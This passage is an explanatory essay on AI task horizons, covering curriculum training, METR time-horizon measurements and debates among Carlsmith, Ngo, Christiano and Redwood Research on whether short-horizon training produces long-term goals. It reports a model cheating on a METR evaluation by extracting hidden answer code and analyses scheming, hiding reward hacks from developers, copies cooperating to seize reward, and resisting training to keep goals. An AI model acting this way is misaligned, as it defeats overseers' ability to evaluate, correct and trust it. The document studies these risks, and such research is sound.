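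If long training tasks are scarce, developers can build them out of short ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, joined grade-school math word problems into chains, so that the answer to each problem supplied a number needed in the next. In one chain, the answer to the first problem is a babysitter's earnings, and the wallet in the second problem costs ten times that amount. The researchers rewarded a model only if its final answer was correct.

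They trained Qwen-2.5-3B in stages, on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. This is close to Christiano's schedule of growing horizons. They compared it with equal amounts of training on single problems alone or on chains of five alone. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

| Problems in the chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
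| Before this training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Growing chains, up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The top row contradicts the assumption of constant, independent errors. A model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve 68.5% of pairs, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor to the formula. If $s_j$ is the probability that everything is still correct after problem $j$, then

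$$s_j=p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy on a single problem and $\sigma_j$ is the model's reliability at the extra work that a chain requires, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The starting model's $\sigma_2$ works out at 0.51. After training on growing chains it was 0.79, while $p$ had risen only from 0.83 to 0.86. Without the change in $\sigma_2$, accuracy on pairs would have risen to about 38% instead of 58.5%.

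Better accuracy on each step lengthened the tasks the model could complete by much less than the simple formula predicts, because the model also needed a skill it could not practice on single problems. Some of the drop in accuracy from one problem to two may have a simpler cause, such as unfamiliar wording or awkward numbers in the joined problems.

Training on progressively longer chains improved accuracy on chains longer than any the model had practised. After it trained on chains of up to three problems, its accuracy on chains of four rose from 6.7% to 15.6%. The gains on chains of six to eight problems are also horizon generalisation, but accuracy there is very low. By the measure Myers and colleagues used for their robots, the fully trained model keeps 68% of its success when the chain grows from one problem to two, 32% from two to four and 12% from four to eight. The share falls with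 each doubling, as it did for the ant in the maze.

The researchers also allowed up to 128 attempts at each problem in chains of six to eight. The model trained on chains of increasing length stayed well ahead, while one trained only on single problems did little better than the original model. They take this as evidence that the training taught a new ability instead of making an existing one more dependable. In other subjects, accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, though accuracy on geometry fell slightly.

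Motwani and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, growing chains are far cheaper than starting with the longest ones. When only the final answer earns a reward, the strength of the training signal relative to the noise is proportional to

$$N s_h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $s_h$ is the success rate on chains of length $h$. Because $s_h$ shrinks exponentially with length, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially. If the model has mastered each shorter length before moving on, the number needed for an update grows only in proportion to the length.

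The proof is less useful to a developer for tasks longer than those in the last stage of training, because it assumes that practice on shorter chains cannot improve $\sigma_j$ for a longer one. In this model, training on chains of five helps with chains of eight only by making the first five problems and the basic skill more reliable. The proof is therefore a good argument for raising the training horizon gradually, but not for stopping early and hoping that the model will manage longer tasks.

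*R-Horizon* (2025) also chains existing problems together for training, and *KLong* (2026) trains agents with time limits that increase over successive stages of reinforcement learning. Both raise the training horizon with few extra resources, but the developer still has to rely on transfer from artificial chains to tasks that are long for other reasons.

### When a longer task looks different

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a model trained on short tasks can fail at long ones for a reason other than the number of steps. The agents process tables of data with tools that sort rows, remove rows or select columns. Each step produces a new table, and later steps build on earlier ones. The agent sees all the tables made so far and two instructions, one for the correct next step and one from elsewhere in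 the same task. It must choose between them and write the matching command. The software rejects wrong commands without damaging any tables, and the agent may use up to twice as many commands as the task needs.

The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on correct actions from 200 four-step tasks. They then tested it on longer tasks, with all the tables visible and again with the contents of the irrelevant ones hidden. These are the numbers of tasks completed out of 20:

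| | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 4 steps, all tables visible | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Trained on 4 steps, irrelevant tables hidden in the test | – | 20 | 18 |
| Trained on the same length as the test, all tables visible | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The bottom row shows that a network of this size can learn 16-step tasks. The middle row shows that a network trained on four-step tasks had already learned nearly everything it needed for 16-step ones, as long as each decision resembled those in its training.

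Compounding errors can't be the main cause of the failure. Nie and colleagues also tested single decisions, restoring a completely correct state before each one. From the fifth step of a 16-step task onwards, the model chose correctly 50.4% of the time with all tables visible, about the same as choosing between the two instructions at random. Hiding the irrelevant tables raised this to 98.3%. The model's training had never included so many tables at once, because a four-step task does not produce that many.

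Some weather models can run for thousands of steps after training on a few, perhaps partly because their input at step 2,920 is still one description of the whole globe, in the same format as at step 1. A language-model agent's input usually grows throughout the task, so later decisions can be less like the ones it was trained on, even if they are no harder.

Hiding tables removed clutter, but it also gave the model a clue to the answer, because the researchers chose what to hide by looking at the correct next action. To measure the clue's effect, they named the relevant tables but left everything visible. The model then completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step tasks, compared with none without the clue. When they gave the same clue and hid the other tables, it completed 19. The clue therefore explains part of the improvement, but hiding the other tables also helped.

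A developer who doesn't know the answer could still hide all but the two newest tables. In one test of the four-step model, this raised single-decision accuracy on 16-step tasks from 72% to 92%, but the model completed only 4 of the 20 tasks. The step-accuracy formula gives about 5, since $0.92^{16}$ is 26%.

The amount of text does not seem to be the cause either. Adding eight irrelevant tables to an eight-step task more than quadrupled the length of the input, but the number of completed tasks fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20. Nie and colleagues do not claim to know what causes the harm: the content, its position or the way it stands out.

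Changing how a task looks can also ruin performance, even when its length stays the same. The researchers trained models on 16-step tasks with the irrelevant tables hidden, then tested them on other 16-step tasks. Three separately trained models each completed all 50 tasks when the tables were hidden and none when they were visible.

These results may not generalise far. The transfer from four steps to 16 was shown in one trained copy of one small model, although the benefit of hiding tables also appeared on 20 new tasks. The researchers did not test whether larger models transfer from short table tasks to long ones. Real agents also have to plan, recover from damage and decide what to look at. Deciding what to look at is much of the work of running a shop.

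Nie and colleagues found a different pattern in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science experiments. A 27-billion-parameter model trained only on tasks of up to 24 actions completed 26 of 30 short runs but only 5 of 30 runs on tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The long tasks were also different kinds of experiment, so length may not be the cause. Accuracy on single decisions would have been a poor basis for choosing a model here. Training on a mixture of lengths raised the share of single decisions that matched a reference solution from 70% to 82% but lowered the number of completed runs from 46 to 27 out of 90.

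### METR's time horizons

Most long tasks don't divide into equal steps that a researcher can count. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed experts on software and research tasks, then had AI agents attempt them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

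METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures. In terms of the human time $t$ that a task takes, the curve is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable because its task set contained too few long tasks. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes and its 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. The two measures have grown at similar rates.

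The 80% figure also contains less independent information than it seems to. METR (2026) explained that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, an agent can get better at tasks it usually fails and end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and depend heavily on whether any of them were faulty.

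Cheating also makes horizon estimates more uncertain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

A long horizon on these tasks also doesn't guarantee one on work that is harder to score. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them,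 models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

OpenAI's figures suggest a shorter horizon for everyday research. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March 2026, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. This would put the 50% horizon on this work at around two or three hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's data predicted. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, which would distort any trend.

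### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a very simple rule might explain METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate is then

$$P(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This is the step-accuracy formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord compared it to the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete a quarter of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, or 32% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be only 14 minutes.

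If Ord is right, long tasks are hard mainly because they give an agent more chances to fail. Developers could then extend an agent's horizon by making it more reliable on short stretches of work, without training it on long ones. Ord offered the rule as a hypothesis that fitted METR's data fairly well, and he did not claim it would hold for other kinds of task.

Critics object that the time a task takes a human is a poor proxy for the number of steps it takes an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes, since repeated failures can stretch a 20-step task to 80 steps. Longer tasks may also demand different abilities. A five-minute programming task usually has one obvious goal, while an eight-hour experiment requires decisions about what to try, when to give up and how to use the remaining time. Agents'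 horizons also differ between fields, which a single failure rate does not explain.

The data also suggest that agents' failure rate per minute of work falls as tasks get longer. Under Ord's rule, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks lasting about three hours, they should complete 21% of those lasting about six, but the reported figure is 35%. For March, the rule predicts 5%, but the reported figure is 13%. GPT-5's 80% horizon also suggests a falling failure rate. Ord's rule predicts 44 minutes and METR estimates 25, although the estimate is uncertain enough that 44 remains possible.

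This can be consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that mistakes become more frequent as a run goes on, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 5% an hour on half of all tasks and 50% an hour on the other half. It then completes 49% of three-hour tasks and 38% of six-hour ones, close to OpenAI's figures, even though its failure rate on any given task never changes. The tasks on which it goes a long time without failing are mostly the easy ones. The failure rate could even rise within each task without a rise in the average.

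OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Because success varies so much between kinds of work, a researcher cannot tell from a curve fitted to a mix of tasks whether an agent's work deteriorates over a long run.

### Training horizons that nobody publishes

METR's results would be strong evidence of horizon generalisation if Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos Preview only on tasks of up to an hour. If Anthropic had trained it on 16-hour tasks, the results would show only that the model performs well within its training horizon. AI companies rarely publish the lengths of their training tasks, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

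The seven-month doubling time is equally ambiguous. Models may have become better at extending skills learned on short tasks. Developers may instead have lengthened the training tasks each year, in which case the trend partly reflects how quickly they did so. Long episodes are expensive, which discourages developers from training on them, but growing revenues and curricula like those of Motwani and colleagues make it easier.

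*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that companies may train on the kinds of task METR uses. Many of METR's longer tasks were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning projects, and OpenAI has openly aimed to improve its programming models in these areas. The essay counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most when it was published, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's measured horizon. Such training could therefore lengthen the horizon without making the model better at running a shop.

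The software around a model can also extend its horizon. Nie and colleagues raised the number of tasks a model completed from 0 to 18 out of 20 without changing its weights. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists separating a model's contribution from that of its surrounding software as an open problem. Training on long runs may teach agents habits as well as skills. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained on longer recordings kept working for longer, sometimes after they had solved the task.

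A developer could test this by training three copies of one model on tasks of up to 15 minutes, one hour and four hours respectively, with the same total compute and surrounding software. If the copies did about equally well on 16-hour tasks, what they learned on short tasks would be carrying over to long ones. If each did well only on tasks no longer than those it trained on, the developer would have to keep lengthening the training tasks. Kim, Motwani, Nie and their colleagues have run small versions of this experiment, but no company appears to have published one for a leading model.

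## Arguments about whether short-horizon training produces long-horizon goals

If a company ran that experiment and found that practice on one-hour tasks was enough to prepare a model for 16-hour ones, it would know that the model's skill had carried over, but not what the model would try to achieve with that skill over months or years. In this section, "horizon" means how far ahead a system's goals reach.

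Imagine a system that predicts ten years ahead very well but chooses its actions only to get a high score today. A shopkeeper asks it for advice every morning and scores the advice every evening. The system gives the advice with the highest expected score, and uses its ten-year forecast only where that helps it predict the score. A system with a long-term goal would give the advice that leads to the highest expected value of the shop ten years later. If the shopkeeper is an excellent judge, both systems give the same advice. They differ only when some advice would please the shopkeeper that evening but hurt the shop later.

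Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends scoring a system's reasoning steps directly, partly because this lets developers use machine learning for long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where no outcome is available to train on.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. In one example, a person wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI can work out a plan and adapt it as events unfold, but it cares only about whether the person rewards the next steps it proposes. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to think of them, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the money.

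The example assumes that the AI can't seize control of its own reward, and that judging a plan is easier than making one. Evidence that people often approve clever plans that later fail would count against the second assumption. If people do misjudge plans, Carlsmith expects the result to be plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for an AI takeover. He also accepts that developers may not have enough control over a system's goals to build such an AI, and that someone could fairly easily turn it into a dangerous long-term planner.

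### Which goal carries over

Ngo was responding to Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. In the first of its two scenarios, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, and this slowly leads to catastrophe. A police force might, for example, reduce reported crime without reducing crime. Ngo saw little reason to expect a strong bias towards measurable goals in systems that had learned to reason on quick tasks and then moved to slow ones. He pointed out that people in an unfamiliar field soon learn sophisticated concepts from spoken instructions and pursue those, not just whatever is easy to measure.

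In the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano replied that many of the methods that would extend a model's horizon from 100 days to 10,000 would leave it with goals closely related to its short-range ones. A model that had learned to minimise reported crime over 100 days could go on doing so over 10,000. He drew a partial parallel with firms, whose long-run aims of earning money and surviving are continuous with figures they can measure sooner. He drew another with human evolution. People want children even in unfamiliar circumstances and care about their legacies, and these desires look like extensions of reproductive fitness, although many other human desires look accidental.

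This argument requires that a system keep the same goal when it applies its planning method to longer horizons. A system trained to lower reported crime that later let reported crime rise in order to reduce actual crime would be evidence against the argument. Christiano was agnostic about whether systems would pursue the measured objective or unrelated values that arose during training, but he thought both outcomes were bad.

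Ngo objected that a goal like reducing crime is far too underspecified to carry over in this way. If a model has learned to send patrols to busy streets, its goal could be to prevent crime, prevent reports of crime or please the police chief. Over ten years these goals require very different actions, and short examples can't show which one the model has learned. Ngo thought a model was more likely to generalise to "follow instructions", because every task contains an instruction. He thought language pre-training and simulated tasks could supply enough examples to specify that concept reasonably well. He did not think this made AI safe, because he expected developers to supply enough examples to encourage influence-seeking too.

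Christiano answered that "do what the instruction-giver would rate highly" is just as general. The difference between long and short tasks gives no reason to expect one goal over the other, because both are equally unfamiliar over long spans. But the training data may favour aiming for ratings. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 tasks, and on 980 of them doing what the person asked earns the best rating. On the other 20, an answer that only looks finished gets a higher rating than an honest partial one. A model that aims for ratings would earn more reward on those 20 tasks than a model that follows instructions, and the same reward on the rest.

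Ngo replied that the model receives instructions and acts on them, but doesn't need to observe its reward. Early in training, it may lack the concept of reward, and it won't be good at fooling people. He therefore thought its goals would form more naturally around what people intend. He called these intuitions "very fuzzy" and accepted that tasks that reward fooling people would weaken his argument. Christiano thought models were already starting to respond to quirks in how people labelled and evaluated their work.

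The dispute between Ngo and Christiano depends partly on whether a model learns what people mean before it learns how they mark its work. Ngo's premise looks weaker for a language model whose pre-training text explains reinforcement learning, because that model may start with the concept of reward. A developer could test this by training a model on tasks with a known marking error, then giving it new tasks where exploiting the same error would earn a higher mark but the instructions clearly forbid it. The result would be evidence against Ngo if the model exploited the error anyway, and against Christiano if the model could describe the error but still followed the instructions.

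A goal of earning high ratings is ambiguous, because the rating could be the number that the training algorithm uses, the entry in a dataset or the signal from a sensor. Christiano noted that a deployed model might confirm that no training process was evaluating it. It would never have encountered that situation in training, and its goal might no longer be clear.

### Feedback for training and feedback for deployed systems

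Ngo then distinguished the feedback developers use to train a system from the feedback they use to evaluate a deployed one. Developers need training feedback for every example, so they can spend very little on each one. They can spend far more on deployment feedback, perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as much according to another commenter, and it can cover much longer periods. Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines spending years studying the effects of the most powerful systems.

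He took this as grounds for optimism. If a system does well on a year-long review that it never trained on, few motives could explain its success. It could be following instructions, or it could want high ratings, but that desire would have to be very specific and extend to reviews unlike any the system had met. The more the review differs from the training feedback, the fewer motives would lead a system to do well on both and still be bad by people's considered standards.

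Christiano expected a smaller difference because developers will keep changing the training process until it produces systems that do well in deployment, so deployment feedback also selects systems, though more slowly. He thought training and deployment feedback basically differ only in degree, while what people really want is something else that nobody can define cleanly. He suggested imagining training feedback as people's verdicts after one week, deployment feedback as their verdicts after a year, and what people care about as their verdicts after 100 years. He considered this case much better than the real one, but still saw a significant chance of systems that work over a year but not indefinitely.

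Some invented numbers show where the two men differ. Suppose that 30% of training methods produce the intended goal, 10% produce a goal of looking good to reviewers, and 60% produce something visibly bad. Developers try methods until one passes the review. If the first two kinds always pass and the third never does, the chance that they end up with the intended goal is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.1}=75\%.$$

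The review removes the visibly bad systems but doesn't change the three-to-one ratio between the others. This is why Christiano stressed that developers can't even test which techniques generalise well, since both kinds of bad generalisation he worried about would look good over long spans. Ngo argues that the 10% should be much smaller, because a system has no practice at pleasing reviewers it has never encountered.

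Developers could test this by keeping one expensive measure secret and never using it to choose between systems. If scores on that measure improved along with the others, Christiano's worry would seem less pressing. If they lagged, Ngo would have to explain why systems were learning to satisfy particular reviews.

They also disagreed about how bad a failure would have to be. Ngo thought a system used mainly for individual tasks would have to be very misaligned to carry out a systematic plan of deception, and his argument didn't require the system to stay aligned forever. Christiano put the chance of an intended generalisation, if people really try for one, between 25% and 75%. He was more hopeful about a series of "short hops", in which models generalise well enough to help train slightly smarter ones, than about a single generalisation that holds without limit. By the end he wasn't sure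 that he and Ngo had a large quantitative disagreement.

### Whether long-horizon training needs a robust motivation

Ngo doubted that long-horizon training would determine a system's goals. One of his reasons was that an agent will never find rewards that arrive after months unless it already has a robust motivation, meaning a goal it keeps pursuing in unfamiliar situations and over unfamiliar lengths of time. If he is right, the goals that matter form during short-horizon training, and the later training mostly teaches the agent how to achieve them.

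Christiano offered his 1-day predictor, fine-tuned to forecast 100 days ahead, as a counterexample. He thought that if such a model had a robust motivation, that motivation would most likely be to predict accurately, but he didn't see why the model needed one.

The example works for prediction because a predictor does not have to discover how to earn reward. After 100 days the outcome is recorded, and the algorithm can use it to correct the forecast, however bad it was. By contrast, an agent that abandons a 100-day project on day three learns almost nothing about the other 97 days. Christiano added that developers can train agents using a learned predictor as a simulator, which would weaken this distinction between predictors and agents. However, this approach works only to the extent that the simulator's rollouts are reliable.

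The experiments with growing chains of school problems suggest that even an agent can manage without a lasting goal. In their simplified model, Motwani and colleagues prove that gradually lengthening the chain is equivalent in effect to rewarding every step of the full-length task. At each stage, the agent only needs to be competent enough at the previous length to succeed sometimes at the new one. *The Horizon Gap* describes how supervising intermediate steps has also become a central problem in training agents for long tasks. These methods let the agent earn rewards sooner, so it does not have to persist for months without any.

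Ngo could reply that an agent that can work on a task for a month already has a robust motivation in the relevant sense. But persisting at a familiar kind of task is different from keeping a goal when circumstances change. Ngo's claim would be right if training on long projects worked only for agents whose goals already survived such changes. An agent that learned to complete month-long projects with the help of intermediate rewards, but dropped its goal as soon as the setting became unfamiliar, would be a counterexample.

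Ngo's doubt that long-horizon data would reshape an agent's motivations also depends on how much training it takes to change a goal. Christiano thought this might take very little data if a model already knew everything it needed about the world and training only had to select a motivation.

### How a goal could outgrow its episode

In Carlsmith's sense, an episode covers only consequences that can affect training. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can last longer than six months, because consequences after 1 July cannot affect how the weights are adjusted. An episode may still be longer than what developers call an episode, such as one game or one conversation. For example, depending on the training algorithm, an agent may learn to give up reward today to get more tomorrow, even though its developers treat each day as a separate episode.

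A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the episode ends. Training on ten-minute episodes can't directly reward such a goal, but it can still produce one. If an agent practises collecting gold coins for ten minutes at a time, it may earn the same reward whether its goal is "get as many coins as possible in ten minutes" or "get as many coins as possible, ever".

Carlsmith describes two ways the longer goal could arise. In one, it appears by itself, because goals may not come with time limits by default. A model that has learned to solve the problem it is given may still have the goal of getting it solved after its five minutes are up. Making the model indifferent to everything after minute five could take extra work that developers don't know how to do.

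Carlsmith finds it more plausible that short-horizon training could produce long-horizon goals because a model may measure time differently from the calendar. During training, a model might learn to finish within 100 clicks or a certain number of simulated steps. In deployment, 100 clicks could take a minute or a month, so a goal limited by clicks can extend past the end of an episode measured in days.

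On the other side, training gives no direct support to a beyond-episode goal and penalises it whenever pursuing it lowers reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem within the next century, it gets no credit for a solution. Developers can create such conflicts deliberately, for instance by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in return for more later and penalising it when it accepts. If long-range goals kept appearing after thorough training of this kind, they would be harder to remove than Carlsmith hopes. If models without this training rarely accepted the trade, that would be evidence against the idea that goals lack time limits by default.

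This remedy works best before a model has situational awareness, which here means understanding that it is in training and how training will change it. A model that understands this and wants coins forever may refuse the trade to keep training from changing its goal. It would then look the same as a model that refuses because it cares only about the next ten minutes.

Training itself could also lengthen the goal. Suppose a model understands its situation and has a short-term curiosity that sometimes reduces its reward. Extending that curiosity into the distant future might give the model a reason to earn high reward now, so that it survives training and can satisfy its curiosity later. Training could then favour the longer-term goal because it produces good behaviour.

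Short-horizon training can produce a long-horizon goal only if small adjustments to the weights lead from the short goal to the long one, with each step increasing the reward. Suppose a model receives a reward of 0.80 when its goal extends an hour ahead, 0.79 when it extends a day, and 0.95 when it extends ten years, because only the ten-year goal gives it a reason to do what training rewards. If the model starts at one hour, lengthening the horizon slightly lowers the reward, so training pushes it back towards shorter horizons and never reaches ten years.

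Carlsmith compares lengthening a model's goals through small training changes to trying to turn a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly changing the strength of connections in his brain. He doubts that it would work but does not rule it out, since people have wrongly thought that evolution could not produce an eye in small steps. Researchers could test the idea by saving copies of a model throughout training. Goals that lengthened gradually as reward rose would support it, while a sudden change with no intermediate gain in reward would count against it.

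In the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), one reader argued that if rewards depend only on actions within some period $T$, a system should secretly seek power only when that pays off within $T$, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that no such $T$ links how far ahead people plan to their past rewards. For example, his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan.

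Byrnes was speaking about a hypothetical future AI that learns more like the human brain does, and he made a weaker claim about current language models. His son may also have planned a career because he enjoys having an ambition now, or enjoys the approval it brings. The example clearly shows that someone can plan beyond the span of past rewards, but it is weaker evidence that they care about the result for its own sake. Better evidence would be a child giving up something he enjoys now for the career, with nobody to praise him for it.

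### Training on long episodes, or training for long-term aims

Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals only somewhat more likely. If training rewards an action's results a month later, it directly pushes the model to care about that month, but not about anything later. The basic argument against beyond-episode goals therefore applies to month-long episodes as much as to five-minute ones. But longer episodes give the model more practice at thinking about distant consequences, which it could use to pursue a long-range goal. Carlsmith also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model used to caring about a year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely, though he can't justify it.

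A month-long episode also gives a misaligned model more time to seize control of the reward. If the model's only goal is reward within the episode, any attempt that could succeed within a month may be worth making.

Developers can instead use short episodes to train an AI to have a long-term goal. A company that wants an AI to maximise profit over three years may reward actions today that look likely to raise that profit. If the training works as intended, the AI comes to care about profit in three years' time, a goal that extends beyond the episode. But it could learn to care about getting a good assessment instead.

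How far ahead a goal formed in this way reaches depends on what the assessors have in mind when they give the reward, not on the length of the episode. Carlsmith thinks their judgements would be noisier than real outcomes. An assessor may see that a strategy will probably make the company successful but miss the harm it will do to other people. A reward given after three years could reflect that harm. Two different long-term goals can therefore earn the same reward today, and the developer may instil the wrong one.

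Carlsmith's argument about short episodes would be weaker if early assessments separated good long-range strategies from harmful ones nearly as well as the eventual outcomes did. To test this, assessors could score historical plans on their first month alone, and researchers could compare the scores with everything the plans went on to cause, including effects the assessors weren't asked about. For long episodes, researchers could compare models trained on one-hour tasks with models trained on one-month tasks. If both gave up equally little reward for results beyond the end of their episodes, his suspicion about training on longer episodes would look unfounded.

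Companies routinely train chatbots to be harmless using short conversations, but they want the chatbots to refuse to help build a bomb even if it wouldn't go off for a decade. This training need not give a chatbot a goal about the next decade, because an aversion to helping with bombs would produce the same refusals.

Carlsmith's subjective estimate was a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed, situationally aware model would scheme if it were somewhat better than human and trained by standard methods on diverse long-horizon tasks. This estimate also depends on whether going along with training would help a model achieve a long-term goal, so it doesn't measure how often long-term goals arise.

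### Reward in this episode, or in later ones too

More recent arguments concern models that pursue reward itself. An on-episode reward seeker pursues high reward only in the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward seeker also pursues rewards in later episodes, perhaps including rewards given to other copies with the same weights. A beyond-episode reward seeker therefore has a reason to hide its aims, cooperate with its copies and wait for a chance to take control of its reward.

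*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from Redwood Research, which studies risks from misaligned AI, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so a single conversation can contain more than one. A model may get one reward for a programming task and another for reporting honestly how it did the task. If it used a trick to pass the tests, an honest report earns 1 point, but the developers will then block the trick, which could have earned a point in each of 50 later episodes. An on-episode reward seeker, which cares only about reward in the current episode, reports the trick, while a beyond-episode reward seeker hides it, giving up 1 point to protect 50. Training then makes hiding the trick less likely, because the reward for the current episode reflects only the lost point.

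The case for on-episode reward seeking depends on conflicts like this being common in training. Such conflicts would also arise if several copies worked on the same code and each earned reward only for its own part, because a copy that helped the others would earn less. If developers keep every episode separate, a concern for later reward may not reduce a model's reward in any episode, so it may persist through training. The case would be weaker if models trained on many interacting episodes continued to give up their own reward to benefit other copies.

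Ideas that a model acquires before reinforcement learning may make it more likely to seek reward across all its copies, rather than only in the current conversation. Its pre-training text usually describes an AI system by a single name, and developers may train it to show the same character in every conversation. If the model then comes to seek reward for itself, "itself" could naturally mean every copy. This argument would fail if models identified with the current conversation, or if a little training could change what they identified with. That change might be small, since the model would still seek reward, but over a different span.

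Redwood Research gives another reason to expect simple reward seeking rather than scheming. A schemer must reason that it should pursue reward only while doing so serves its long-term goal. If it never uses that condition in training, it may lose the ability to apply it and end up just pursuing reward. This assumes that training erodes reasoning a model does not use. The argument would be much weaker if researchers gave a model such a conditional aim, trained it for a long time in settings where the condition never mattered, and found the aim intact.

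A model that seeks reward only within the current episode can still be dangerous if it thinks the episode is long. If it expects its reward after writing one short program, it has little time to seize power, but if it regards its whole deployment as a single episode, it might have months. Its goals could then extend further into the future in deployment than they ever did in training, even though it would still be maximising reward within the episode.

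Developers could tell the two kinds apart with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container. An on-episode reward seeker should accept and give itself the highest possible reward, since it seeks reward only within the current episode and has no reason to avoid being withdrawn from use later. A beyond-episode reward seeker has a reason to decline, because it might lose future episodes by accepting. But a model may also decline because it doesn't believe the offer or doesn't seek reward. If developers train against models that accept, the resulting models may distrust such offers or prioritize remaining in use over reward.

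## Experiments on how far ahead trained systems' goals reach

The arguments so far concern goals, but experiments record answers and actions. A researcher can learn a model's stated preference by asking whether it would prefer $20 today or $50 in a year. To study behaviour, a researcher can watch an agent run a shop and see whether it pays for repairs that save money only next year. A goal is harder to establish, because it should explain a system's choices across many situations, including unfamiliar ones where pursuing it means giving up something else. In this section, "horizon" still means how far ahead a system's goals reach.

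### Learners that should ignore the future

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an early test, motivated by recommendation systems. A system that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by modelling its audience better or by changing the audience to be easier to predict. Changing the audience improves accuracy only later, so training only on immediate results should give the system no incentive to do it.

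To check this, they had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

By defecting, the agent always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should have learned to defect every time, even though cooperating would have earned it more in the long run.

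Agents trained in this way almost always defected. Many learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and an outer loop regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation was especially common in large populations that the outer loop ranked often. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just done so, which raises its reward at the moment of ranking.

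Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, again with a discount factor of zero. Because it tended to repeat its moves, cooperation mostly followed cooperation, which earns 0, and defection mostly followed defection, which earns −0.5. The algorithm therefore credited the present move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

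These results support Carlsmith's warning that an episode can be longer than developers intend. The discount factor limited credit to one step, but copying whole agents let later consequences affect training. Developers may do something similar whenever they choose between models by their long-run results, as Watt-Meyer and colleagues did with their climate model.

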